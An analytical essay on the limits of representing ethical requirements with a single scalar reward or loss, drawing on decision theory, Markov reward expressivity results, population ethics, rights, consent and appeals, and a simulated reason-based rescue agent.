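Philosophers who "consequentialise" moral theories say that a ranking of outcomes can include duties. Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible moral theory has a matching ranking, under which the acts it permits are those with the best outcomes. Duties seem a poor fit for utility, because a duty not to lie is different from a goal of having fewer lies in the world. But these rankings treat the act and who did it as part of the outcome. If I must not lie even to stop two other people from lying, I can rank "I lie once" below "two others lie".

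Some designers already assign different losses to the same number of deaths, depending on how the deaths happen. The driving program in *The Ethical Decision Head* has an optional penalty for deliberately swerving into one pedestrian to save others.

The method needs a broad definition of an outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward consequentialist only if it ignores how the outcome came about. A consequentialist reward must therefore be the same for a lie and an honest mistake that have the same effects.

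Campbell Brown argues that a single ranking can't represent every moral theory. One ranking shared by everybody can't match a theory that gives each person different aims, though this matters little for an ethical loss, which usually belongs to one system. Brown's other examples include theories with real moral dilemmas, where every available act is wrong. A ranking of a few options can't represent such a dilemma because it always puts at least one option at the top, just as defining loss as the shortfall from the best option always gives some option a loss of zero.

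Duties that apply moment by moment are also hard to represent with a single loss. Suppose that a system could avoid telling five lies tomorrow by telling one today. A loss that counts all the system's lies favours lying today, but a duty not to lie now forbids it. To match the duty, the designer would need a new loss each day, in which that day's lies outweigh all later ones.

Even when a ranking matches a moral theory, someone has to know what the theory permits before writing the ranking down. The ranking may also violate independence or continuity, in which case no utility function represents it.

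### Three ways to calculate the number

An overall score is any number given to a decision rule as a whole, calculated in any way. An averaged score gives a number to each complete outcome and averages these numbers, weighted by probability, as expected utility does. A step reward, called a Markov reward in reinforcement learning, gives a number to each step based only on the current situation and action, then adds up the numbers, often with less weight on later steps. Step rewards are the most restrictive of the three and overall scores the least.

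The table shows which of them can rank decision rules correctly for several requirements.

| Requirement | Overall score | Averaged score | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave incomparable options unranked | No | No | No |
| Put a continuous quantity strictly first | No | No | No |
| Keep average harm under a limit, or minimise the worst-decile mean | Yes | No | No |
| Avoid gambling with the final total | Yes | Yes | No |
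| Treat two similar cases alike | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stay able to return to the start, in any environment | Yes | No | No |

A step reward can work for the last three rows if the system has more information, such as a record of what has happened or a map. With a map, an averaged score can also handle the last row.

### Values that resist comparison

Completeness requires that any two options can be ranked or judged equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on why this requirement may be too strong. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. There may be no common respect in which to compare happiness and justice.

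Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. Suppose a city thinks that neither a new library nor a new hospice is better, and still thinks so after £1,000 of books is added to the library plan. The original plans were not equally good, because the extra books would then have made the library the better plan. No single score can represent these judgements, since equal scores for the original plans would rank the improved library above the hospice, and unequal scores would rank one of the original plans above the other.

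The city has to build something, and a single number can represent whichever plan it picks, but the number does not show that the choice was open. This matters if a system could have asked someone before acting. Keeping two separate scores would preserve that information, with one plan counting as better only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

### Strict priority

Designers can enforce strict priorities by comparing options on one quantity first and using a second only to break ties, as Neufeld's Pac-Man agent did with punishments and game points. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a single number can't always represent such a ranking.

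Suppose a system must first minimise harm, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Among options with equal harm, it must prefer a fast journey to a slow one. Imagine a score that ranks all these options correctly, with higher scores for better options:

1. At each level of harm, the fast journey must score higher than the slow one, so there is a gap between the two scores.
2. There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so every gap contains at least one fraction. Pick one for each level of harm.
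3. The gaps can't overlap. A slow journey with 0.3 units of harm must score higher than a fast one with 0.4, so the whole gap for 0.3 lies above the gap for 0.4. Every level of harm therefore gets a different fraction.
4. Someone could write all the fractions in an endless list, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every number from 0 to 1. There are therefore more levels of harm than fractions, which contradicts step 3.

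The imagined score can't exist. The argument doesn't depend on adding, averaging or forgetting the past, so no cleverer formula will help.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that strict priority breaks only continuity, one of the four conditions for representing preferences with a single number. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences meeting the other three conditions still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers compared in order, with later numbers mattering only when the earlier ones tie. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives up a large reward to take a safer path, but from another position, where both paths are equally safe, it takes the one with more reward. The agent needs two numbers for each path, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

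In practice, a computer may record harm only in steps. If the steps are hundredths and return lies between 0 and 1, then return − weight × harm ranks less harm above more for any weight above 100, and return only breaks ties. This ranking can fail when harm is uncertain. With a penalty of 1 million for a disaster, a system that maximizes the expected score will accept the risk for 1 extra unit of return whenever the probability of disaster is below one in a million. A larger finite penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it.

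That may be an advantage. In the strict version, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe option. Nearly every journey carries some chance of a fatal crash, so a car with this priority would take any detour that reduced that chance even slightly. A maximum acceptable risk, like the one in Geisslinger's planner, avoids this because any risk below it is acceptable.

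### Attitudes to risk

Many people reject the independence axiom. In 1953, Maurice Allais described choices in which reasonable people violate it, because they value certainty more than expected utility allows. The worst-decile mean, which designers use to control rare disasters, violates it too.

Suppose plan P always does 1 unit of harm, while plan Q does 10 units in 5% of cases and none in the rest. The worst-decile mean, which is the average harm in the worst tenth of cases, is 1 for P and 5 for Q, so P scores better. Now suppose that whichever plan the agency picks has a 90% chance of being cancelled, in which case it does no harm. P then does 1 unit of harm in 10% of cases, so its worst-decile mean is still 1. Q does 10 units in 0.5% of cases, so its worst-decile mean falls to 0.5. Q now scores better, although the chance of cancellation is the same for both plans.

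Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on average harm causes similar reversals. If the limit is 2 units, a plan with a return of 4 and 2 units of harm is acceptable, but one with a return of 10 and 4 units of harm isn't. If each plan has a 50% chance of being cancelled, its average return and harm are halved, so both plans are within the limit. The second is then better, with an average return of 5 compared with 2 for the first.

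A single overall score can still represent each requirement, since the worst-decile mean is itself a number, but an average of scores for individual outcomes cannot. Defenders of expected utility can reply that the reversals are a defect in the requirements, because an agency that minimises the worst-decile mean would choose Q while cancellation was possible and then prefer P once it learned that the plan was going ahead.

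An agent can be cautious without violating independence. Suppose one option reliably earns 5 points and another has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5 points. But if utility is the square root of the points, the safe option has an expected utility of about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. An agent that maximizes expected utility, and so satisfies independence, would take the safe option. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* suggests that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, but independence rules out only some of them.

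### Rewards that see only the current step

Reinforcement learning adds a restriction that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In practice, that signal is usually a reward given at each step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no suitable step reward. One is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A similar ethical requirement is to treat like cases alike. Suppose a program handles two identical benefit claims in turn. Approving both is acceptable and so is refusing both, but approving only one isn't. Each decision earns a reward that ignores the other decision:

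- "Approve both" must beat "refuse the first, approve the second". The second decision is the same, so approving the first claim must earn more than refusing it.
- "Refuse both" must beat "approve the first, refuse the second". Refusing the first claim must therefore earn more than approving it.

They can't both be true. If the program's description of its situation includes its first decision, the problem disappears, because the second reward can then depend on whether the two decisions match.

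Another of Abel and colleagues' examples concerns a situation that never arises. Two decision rules that differ only in that situation produce the same outcomes, so they earn the same total reward. Bowling and colleagues conclude that a preference between them isn't really about goals. But someone may reasonably care what a security robot would do if its operator ordered it to shoot, even if that never happens. An overall score could capture this concern, but an averaged score can't, even with a full record of the past, because it depends only on what happens.

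Abel and colleagues proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Abel and Ho later restate the theorem as if every finite environment had such a task, which is too strong. In an environment with only one situation, for example, a designer can express any set of acceptable actions by giving each of them a reward of 1 and all other actions 0.

Tasks that no step reward can express aren't rare. When Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable decision rules in small environments, they found inexpressible sets under nearly all the conditions they tried. They also give an efficient method that either finds a suitable step reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a complete model of the environment.

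Bowling and colleagues explain how much of the problem comes from using a reward that ignores the past. If preferences meet the original four conditions, the reward for each step can be the change it makes to the utility of the whole history, and these rewards add up to the final utility. Singh and colleagues' Craftax budget works this way, which is why their agent needed its running totals. A reward that ignores the past requires a fifth condition. Roughly, a step can reduce how much later differences matter, but it can't increase how much they matter or change which later events are better.

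Skalse and Abate examine three common types of task, the first of which has several objectives. They prove that a step reward can reproduce a ranking based on several totals only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those totals. Suppose a hospital has 10 nurse-hours for two wards and wants the worse-off ward to get as many as possible. The best plan gives each ward 5. Under any weighted sum, this plan scores halfway between the two plans that give one ward everything, so it can't beat both. The smaller of the two wards' totals is a single number that ranks the plans correctly, but it isn't a weighted sum.

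This is consistent with the theorem that a large enough weight can make an ethical decision rule optimal. That theorem concerns only the best rule, while Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every rule correctly. They accept that any single fixed rule is optimal under some step reward. Their stricter test is reasonable because training seldom finds the best rule, so the order of the others matters.

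The second type involves risk. Under the square-root utility, the first point adds 1 to utility and the second adds about 0.41, so the value of a point depends on how many the agent already has. Skalse and Abate prove that no step reward can reproduce such a curve across all possible histories if each step counts for at least half as much as the one before, as it nearly always does in practice. They note an exception for environments where the current situation reveals the whole history.

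The third type, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the building can list every room with no way back and penalise entering those rooms, but the list may be wrong for another building. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a step reward in each particular environment, but that no step reward works in all of them unless the task didn't really depend on the environment. An averaged score has the same problem, because an agent could take the same route through two buildings but be able to return in only one. A formula that takes the building's map as an input would avoid the problem and still produce one number.

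### Is reward enough?

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. Its example is an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, the agent might learn to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

*Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, notes how closely the pebble example resembles a famous thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The pebble agent may be intelligent, but nothing in its reward makes it care about anyone. The two papers partly answer different questions, since Silver and colleagues discuss what produces ability and the reply is mainly about what produces acceptable goals.

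Silver and colleagues say that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a general method for maximizing one reward should also solve special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that having a single objective is the special case. They also object that the best compromise may be an option that no set of weights would select, such as the moderate option B.

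A curved or thresholded formula can solve that problem, but Vamplew and colleagues think it creates another. The program can't apply the formula until the episode ends, so the agent learns from a single reward. The Craftax budget avoids this by giving the agent a reward at each step.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing preferences is harder to answer. An agent trained only on one combined reward must relearn its behaviour when the weights change, whereas an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each objective can combine them differently straight away. The model by He and colleagues, which takes its weights from the prompt, has a similar advantage. Keeping separate estimates takes more computation, and Vamplew and colleagues estimate that multi-objective work makes up less than 1% of reinforcement-learning research. Their preferred agent still combines its estimates before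 it acts, so much of the practical dispute is about when to combine them.

A rubric with a pass/fail gate for privacy produces a single number and still puts privacy first. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that weighted sums let user satisfaction offset violations of safety or privacy, but its conclusion that scalar objectives can't respect hard priorities is too broad.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that many drives can be combined into one reward, but argues that minimum requirements can't. An animal has to keep its temperature and blood sugar within survivable limits, not maximise them. However, a reward of 1 for staying within every limit and 0 otherwise averages to the probability of survival. That reward can represent the goal of making survival as likely as possible, but not the view that a 99% chance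 is enough and anything higher is no better.

Using several numbers also has limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Miura's proof that some tasks have no suitable step reward even when the reward is a list of numbers. Better record-keeping may help more in such cases. Abel and Ho describe 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which agents keep a running total, so they can aim to keep it within a range.

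### Principles that no ranking can satisfy

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) makes a broader objection based on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several attractive principles in this field can't all be true.

One of the proofs uses four populations. In this version, a life with a welfare of 100 is excellent and a life with a welfare of 1 is barely worth living.

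| Population | People and welfare | Comparison with the population above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people at 100 | |
| 2 | 10 people at 101 and 990 at 1 | No worse: the first 10 gain, and the added lives are worth living |
| 3 | 1,000 people at 2 | At least as good: the total is the same and everyone is equal |
| 4 | 1,000 people at 3 | Better: everyone gains |

By transitivity, population 4 is better than population 1. But according to another principle, some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living. If population 1 is the one with excellent lives, it is at least as good as population 4, which is a contradiction.

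Any formula must violate at least one of the principles. Total welfare is 1,000 in population 1 and 3,000 in population 4, so maximising the total violates the last principle. Average welfare falls from 100 in population 1 to 2 in population 2, so maximising the average makes it bad to add lives worth living. The theorem also applies to a list of numbers compared in strict order of priority, because such a list still ranks every pair of populations.

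Eckersley thinks the problem already affects systems that help allocate medical care, since they trade some people's lifespan and fertility against other people's. Learning from human feedback wouldn't solve it, because the people giving feedback share the conflicting intuitions. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build one into a powerful system while there is so much disagreement.

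Eckersley proposes uncertain objectives instead. One version is a partial ordering, which can leave two outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in the loop must then be uncertain. If only the last were uncertain, the other three would still imply that population 4 is better than population 1, which would settle the last comparison.

The other version gives probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle, so the principles' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%. With four principles, at least one must have a 25% or greater chance of being violated. If one action is clearly more likely than the others to be best, the system could take it, and otherwise it could ask a person.

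A system that averages several possible rewards can act as if it were certain which one is right. If it has 70% confidence in a reward that favours A by 1 point and 30% in one that favours B by 1 point, the average favours A by 0.4, so the system picks A every time. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary training on a single averaged reward is a special case of its method, which handles a range of possible rewards.

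Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems shouldn't use objectives that rank every outcome. The theorems don't quite support this, because he acknowledges that a system that must act will still sometimes violate a principle. A designer could also include asking a person as an option and assign it a loss, so that minimizing an ordinary loss function would determine when the system asks. The better argument for uncertain objectives is that they can stop a system from sacrificing the same principle every time. Eckersley also conjectures that they would make powerful systems less likely to disempower others.

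### Groups with no acceptable action in common

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that no single decision rule can satisfy groups whose moral judgements conflict. In the paper's framework, each group classes every action in a given situation as acceptable or unacceptable. A rule is universally aligned if every action it might select is acceptable to every group. Refusing to answer does not solve the problem.

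Suppose a hospital assistant has to decide how to deliver a terminal diagnosis. One group accepts only telling the patient directly, and another accepts only telling the family first. No action is acceptable to both groups, so no decision rule can satisfy both. Keeping a separate number for each group would not help, because the assistant would still have to choose one action. The result therefore applies to any decision rule, whether or not it uses a single number.

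Habib and colleagues state one of their assumptions too weakly. It requires only that two groups disagree about some action, but the proof needs a situation in which no action is acceptable to everyone. Groups that disagree about one action might both accept another, such as asking the patient how much they want to know, and a rule that always did this would satisfy everyone.

Habib and colleagues also argue that a compromise can fail every group. If each group accepts only its own preferred action and the system picks among these actions at random, every group will sometimes get an action it finds unacceptable. They attribute the random choice to maximising welfare and cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about voters who misreport their preferences. In this example every action satisfies exactly one group, so total satisfaction is the same whichever action the system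 picks. The random choice follows only if the designer also wants to give every group an equal chance.

A softer version allows degrees of acceptability. Each group gives its own favourite action a 1 and every other action a low score, and needs a minimum average score. An equal random choice fails every group once:

number of groups > (1 − low score) ÷ (minimum − low score)

With a low score of 0.1 and a minimum of 0.5, the limit is 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 groups. Two groups would each average 0.55, which is above the minimum, but three would each average only 0.4.

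Habib and colleagues want developers to test how a system behaves when no answer is acceptable to everyone, including whether it always sides with the majority. They also recommend asking people which answers they could accept, rather than which of two is better. Two people who prefer different answers may both accept a third, which a developer who collects only first choices would miss.

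## Ethical considerations that losses tend to leave out

An ethical loss can omit a consideration because nobody measured it, because it isn't an outcome, or because the people responsible for the policy haven't settled it. The cause determines who can fix the omission. An engineer can add a missing measurement, but can't consent on a patient's behalf or decide what a divided public wants, even with perfect data.

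### Effects that nobody measured

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a statistical evaluation of how likely a teenager is to have an accident in the next year. Teenagers must pass both this evaluation and a driving test. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences.

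The scheme looks good by those measures at first. But where a teenager lives predicts accidents, so some families move to richer areas and push up property prices there. Classmates bully the teenagers who fail. Parents can't plan when to buy a car because nobody knows when a child will qualify. The teenagers who pass think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, which eventually cancels out the safety gain.

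The case is invented, but it helps show the limits of better measurement. The state could track property prices, survey teenagers about bullying, and add both to the loss, though someone would have to think of these effects first, and prices may take years to move. Once bullying is a term in the loss, a large enough fall in accidents can also outweigh any amount of humiliation. That may be acceptable if the complaint is only that the teenagers are unhappy, but not if the complaint is that the state has no business calling a girl dangerous because of her address, which is an objection to how the state treats her, whatever the results.

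Life Years from Transplant, a score proposed for allocating kidneys in the United States, would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. According to Wang and colleagues, patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to receive a kidney, so people with early kidney disease would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. Few patients may be that calculating, but the worry was one reason the proposal failed. A loss based on the waiting list would not have counted this effect, because the people affected were not yet on the list.

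Losses tend to leave out people who are affected by a decision but are not its subject. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, observe that most formal measures of fairness represent the people a system judges but rarely others, such as the dependants of someone eligible for parole. Suppose a parole model puts the danger to the public at 6 and the benefit to the prisoner at 4, so it recommends refusal. If the model also counted the prisoner's two children, who would each gain 1.5, the total benefit would be 7 and the recommendation would reverse.

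If a loss function for parole decisions counts the interests of prisoners' children, a prisoner without children can stay in prison while an equally dangerous parent is released. The prisoner without children could reasonably object that parenthood shouldn't earn anyone an earlier release. The children's interests are real, and leaving them out looks like a mistake, but including them doesn't settle which effects a parole board may take into account.

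### Rights as limits on action

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights limit what anyone may do to the people who hold them. He called such a limit a side constraint and contrasted it with the goal of minimizing rights violations.

Suppose a blackmailer has stolen two patients' psychiatric records and will publish them unless a hospital hands over a third patient's. Complying means one violation of privacy, and refusing means two. A loss equal to weight × violations is therefore lower if the hospital complies. This holds for any positive weight, because the weight multiplies both counts equally. A side constraint forbids the exchange, because the hospital may not use the third patient's privacy as a means of protecting the other two.

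The designer could count only violations that the hospital itself commits, so that refusing scores 0 and handing over the file scores 1. As with the duty not to lie, this fails if the hospital could prevent several violations of its own later by committing one now. A filter comes closer to Nozick's idea because it removes forbidden actions before the system scores anything, however large their benefits.

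A hospital cannot rule out every leak, so the designer has to decide how much risk counts as a violation. A filter that blocked only risks above 1% would allow a 0.9% risk to each of a million patients, or about 9,000 expected leaks. Nozick also left open whether a constraint may be violated to prevent a catastrophe, so even a designer who accepts his theory has to decide what the filter should do in that case.

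### Consent, promises and intentions

People can usually waive their rights, so the same surgical cut is treatment if the patient has consented and assault if the patient has refused. A designer can give the system a record of who has consented and lift the filter for those people. A prediction can't replace that record, because a patient who would agree with 95% probability still hasn't agreed.

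Consent also means little if people can't refuse. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, want developers to ask whether people can withdraw from a system completely, whether withdrawing is risky, and whether they have an alternative. A job applicant can try another employer with different criteria, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a defendant can't choose another court.

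Promises raise a similar problem. Suppose a council promises a village that its clinic will stay open for ten years, and a planning system reviews every clinic each month. If breaking the promise adds 5 to the loss, the system recommends closure as soon as closing the clinic would lower the rest of the loss by more than 5. The penalty treats the promise as something the council may break whenever the gain is large enough. The council could rule out early closure instead, but then the system would keep the clinic open even if the villagers would rather have a bus to a bigger one. Only the villagers can release the council from its promise, so someone has to ask them.

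Intentions are harder to encode because two actions can have identical effects and differ only in why someone did them. An official may reject a claim because the claimant doesn't qualify or because he dislikes her nationality, and the claim might fail either way. An engineer can test a system for a similar bias by changing the nationality on the form and checking whether the decision changes. This would show whether nationality affects the decision, but not whether someone intended it to or nobody had checked, and most people regard those as different wrongs.

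### Reasons in place of rewards

In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) objects that ethical rewards reduce morality to the value of outcomes. Such rewards also settle conflicts between duties implicitly, through their sizes. She describes an agent that first works out its duties and then acts on them. The thesis builds on *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which proposes ranked rules that link facts to duties and leave the agent with only the permissible actions.

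The agent delivers parcels in a small simulated world where a narrow bridge crosses a dangerous river. People walk about, stand on the bridge and sometimes fall in. The agent learns two rules:

- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge" that comments on individual cases. If the agent carries on with its delivery while someone drowns, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds this as a rule. The judge also teaches the agent which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and in these experiments the rescue rule does.

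To enforce the duty not to push, a neural network estimates the risk of each move and blocks any move with an estimate above 0.8. The duty to rescue temporarily replaces the delivery task, and a second network steers the agent towards the person in the water.

Dargasz compared this agent with one that she trained by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which gives ethical rewards a large weight.

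| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based agent | Reward-weighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes in which someone fell in | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents carried out a rescue whenever one was needed. The reason-based agent performed fewer rescues because it often completed its delivery, ending the episode, before anyone fell in. But it pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 episodes where its duties conflicted. The reward-weighted agent had learned that a drowning person could survive one more step, so it waited for the bridge to clear.

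Dargasz argues that the reward-weighted agent had learned the quirks of one simulation. It went to the spot where a person was about to fall in and waited there, which would be useless beside a real river. Her agent's ranking didn't depend on such details. She tested her agent in a version of the simulation with random events. Every episode started with one person in the water and a second blocking the bridge, and each collision had a 50% chance of pushing the second person in.

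When the chance of drowning was 10% per step, the agent pushed people in 456 times in 1,000 episodes and completed a rescue in 761. When the chance was 30%, it pushed people in more often (450 times) than it completed a rescue (413). The agent was following its ranking exactly as intended. Dargasz accepts that ignoring probabilities is a limitation. She did not run the reward-weighted agent in the random version, because the method for finding its weight doesn't work there, so the experiments don't show that reasons carry over to new situations better than rewards do.

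The architecture does not guarantee side constraints either. This agent pushes an innocent person into a dangerous river to save somebody else, the kind of trade Nozick ruled out. The judge could reverse the ranking that leads to this choice, and people can read that ranking and argue about it. In a weighted reward, the same choice depends on several numbers and on how the environment works.

The design also still depends on rewards. The rules determine what the agent must do, but the agent learns how to do it from hand-written rewards. The judge expected the agent to keep off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the network had learned only to avoid collisions. The network also saved whoever was nearest, although the judge expected it to save whoever had fallen in first, so after pushing someone in, the agent rescued that person first.

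This agent's duties also rule out reasonable compromises. In another test, the person in the water was stuck but not drowning, and a slightly longer route would have let the agent deliver its parcel on the way. The agent still took the shortest route to the person. A reward-weighted agent did the same, because its weight also put ethics strictly ahead of the task.

### What is owed after a justified wrong

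Even if the agent was right to push, the person in the river still has a complaint. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that when duties conflict, acting on the stronger one doesn't cancel the other. A decent person will feel regret and may owe an apology or some repair. Williams later gave the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels.

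A shortfall of zero doesn't show whether the agent overrode a duty, but a count of violations does if it is kept separate from the total. A reason-based system could also log which duty was overridden and to whom the agent owed it, then apply a further rule that creates a duty of repair.

Such a record would be useful in hospitals. A health service may be right to give a liver to one patient and still owe an explanation to the family of another who died waiting. Software can flag the case and draft a letter of apology. But an apology matters because whoever makes it takes responsibility, so it has to come from a person or an institution.

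### Reasons, appeals and being heard

People value being heard even when it can't change the result. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the researchers set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke in time did.

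A term that a designer might add for how fairly treated people feel is a poor substitute for a real opportunity to object, because a system could lower its loss by arranging hearings that make people feel fairly treated but change nothing.

Wang and colleagues set a higher standard, under which people should get an explanation, have access to the data about them and details of the model, and be able to have mistakes reviewed and corrected. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to meet it. One was COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Mistakes in criminal records have led to wrong scores, and defendants can't correct the information the program uses.

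Wang and colleagues also describe how a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions used incorrect data, and parents had no way to challenge them. The debts ran to hundreds of thousands of euros, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

An agency can include an appeals process in its loss. Suppose appeals cost £300,000 a year and correct 100 mistakes that would each do £2,000 of harm. The process costs £100,000 more than it saves, so the loss is lower without it. The agency could also give each hearing a value separate from the mistakes it corrects. If 1,000 people appeal each year, a value above £100 per hearing would justify keeping the process.

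However, this calculation counts a decision as a mistake only if it departs from the agency's own rules. If a mother proves that the agency has her income wrong, the loss counts the correction as a benefit. If she argues that a second nationality should not count as a sign of fraud, she is objecting to the rule itself, so her appeal only increases the loss. To take her objection seriously, the agency has to be willing to change the loss, and it can't use the current loss to decide whether to do so.

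Appeals are one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise against "predictive optimization", their name for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision on the prediction. The others are:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave school only because the family is moving.
- The predicted outcome is usually a proxy.
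- The people whom a system judges often differ from those in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Error rates differ between groups, and adjusting the algorithm doesn't remove the causes.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

The team reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems, and studied eight in detail. They found evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems, though in 34 of the 56 cases it was partial or circumstantial. They attribute this to company secrecy and a lack of research. Critics now have to prove that a system is harmful, and the team wants developers to have to prove that it is justified instead.

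Wang and colleagues' argument about appeals is weaker as a case against automation itself. Explaining and reviewing decisions takes staff time, which reduces the savings that developers promise, but a system with proper appeals might still cost less than the one it replaced. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they made the narrower claim that such systems fail on their own terms.

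### Questions that the policy has not settled

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty about a standard and the absence of one. If a housing office has always put overcrowded families first, a new system may start out uncertain about that rule, but it can learn it from past cases. Suppose, though, that the councillors have never agreed whether a family that has waited ten years should come before one that became homeless yesterday. Past cases then contain no agreed answer, but a system trained on them would still rank the two families, based on whatever individual officials happened to do.

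The usual responses to this problem resemble three philosophical views about how many grains of sand make a heap. On the first view, there is an exact number that nobody knows, so the solution is to collect more information, as engineers do when they infer people's preferences from their behaviour. On the second, no number is correct, and one response is to refuse to draw a line, as critics do when they compare facial recognition to plutonium and reject it outright. On the third, each community sets its own meaning of "heap", so people can look for an agreed standard, as companies do when they adopt a measure of bias. Dobbe and colleagues think each approach provides only part of the feedback developers need, and they want developers to invite dissent about the specification itself.

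A designer could also program the system to stop and wait for human input when it faces a hard choice, such as the one between the library and the hospice. Ruth Chang suggests this approach, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that she doesn't specify what kind of AI she means. A car in traffic often can't wait for an answer, though a chatbot can. The paper also questions whether picking arbitrarily is always wrong in such cases. In the housing office, stopping might leave one official to decide a question that the whole council had avoided.

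Someone therefore has to decide who takes part. Dobbe and colleagues describe a tension between including enough people for the result to be legitimate and reaching a decision that engineers can use. They are particularly concerned about people who are harmed by the system even though nobody expected them to use it. They say developers should keep open the option of not building the system if people continue to object.

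They don't explain how much dissent should stop a project. If the bar were too low, a single objector could presumably block anything. Not building the system also leaves the existing arrangement in place, and the people harmed by that arrangement may have had no say in it either.

The same question applies to Dargasz's moral judge. In her experiments the judge was a program with fixed rules, but she wants people, perhaps including ethicists, to take over the role. She leaves open who should have that authority.

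Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that a sophisticated algorithm that deals with people should never have a single number as its only objective. They note that people disagree about what fairness requires. Some want laws that treat northerners and southerners alike, while others want northerners and southerners to earn the same on average. They also argue that technology, institutions and history often affect results more than anything people optimise within the limits these set. They add that people don't consistently maximise one quantity, but this proves little, because a hospital can have a consistent objective even if its patients don't.

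Their statistical argument sounds remote from ethics but has a real ethical application. It uses a 1961 result by Willard James and Charles Stein. Suppose an agency measures the needs of three unrelated people, and each measurement has an independent random error with a variance of 1. To reduce the expected total of the squared errors, the agency should not take each measurement at face value. It can do better by multiplying every measurement by:

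1 − 1 ÷ (sum of the squared measurements)

If the measurements are 2, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 9, and the first person's estimated need is 2 × 8/9, or about 1.78. If the third measurement had been 4, the squares would have added up to 24 and her estimate would have been about 1.92, so her assessment depends on a stranger's measurement. An agency that cares only about total error should accept this. Someone who believes she has a right to an assessment of her own case has good reason to object, and total error doesn't account for that objection.

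Kloumann and Tygert favour prohibitions, quick reactions to problems, and trusted judges who resolve conflicts case by case, instead of a single objective. They compare this to a doctor balancing several test results for each patient. They accept that a simple objective may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. A drawback of their approach is that a prohibition introduced after a problem comes too late for the people already harmed.

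Kinney (2025) argues in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* that people who care about both accuracy and fairness have good reasons to judge an algorithm by a weighted sum of measures of the two. His position conflicts with Kloumann and Tygert's less than it appears to, because his argument helps someone who has already chosen the measures, while their best points concern a public that hasn't agreed on them.

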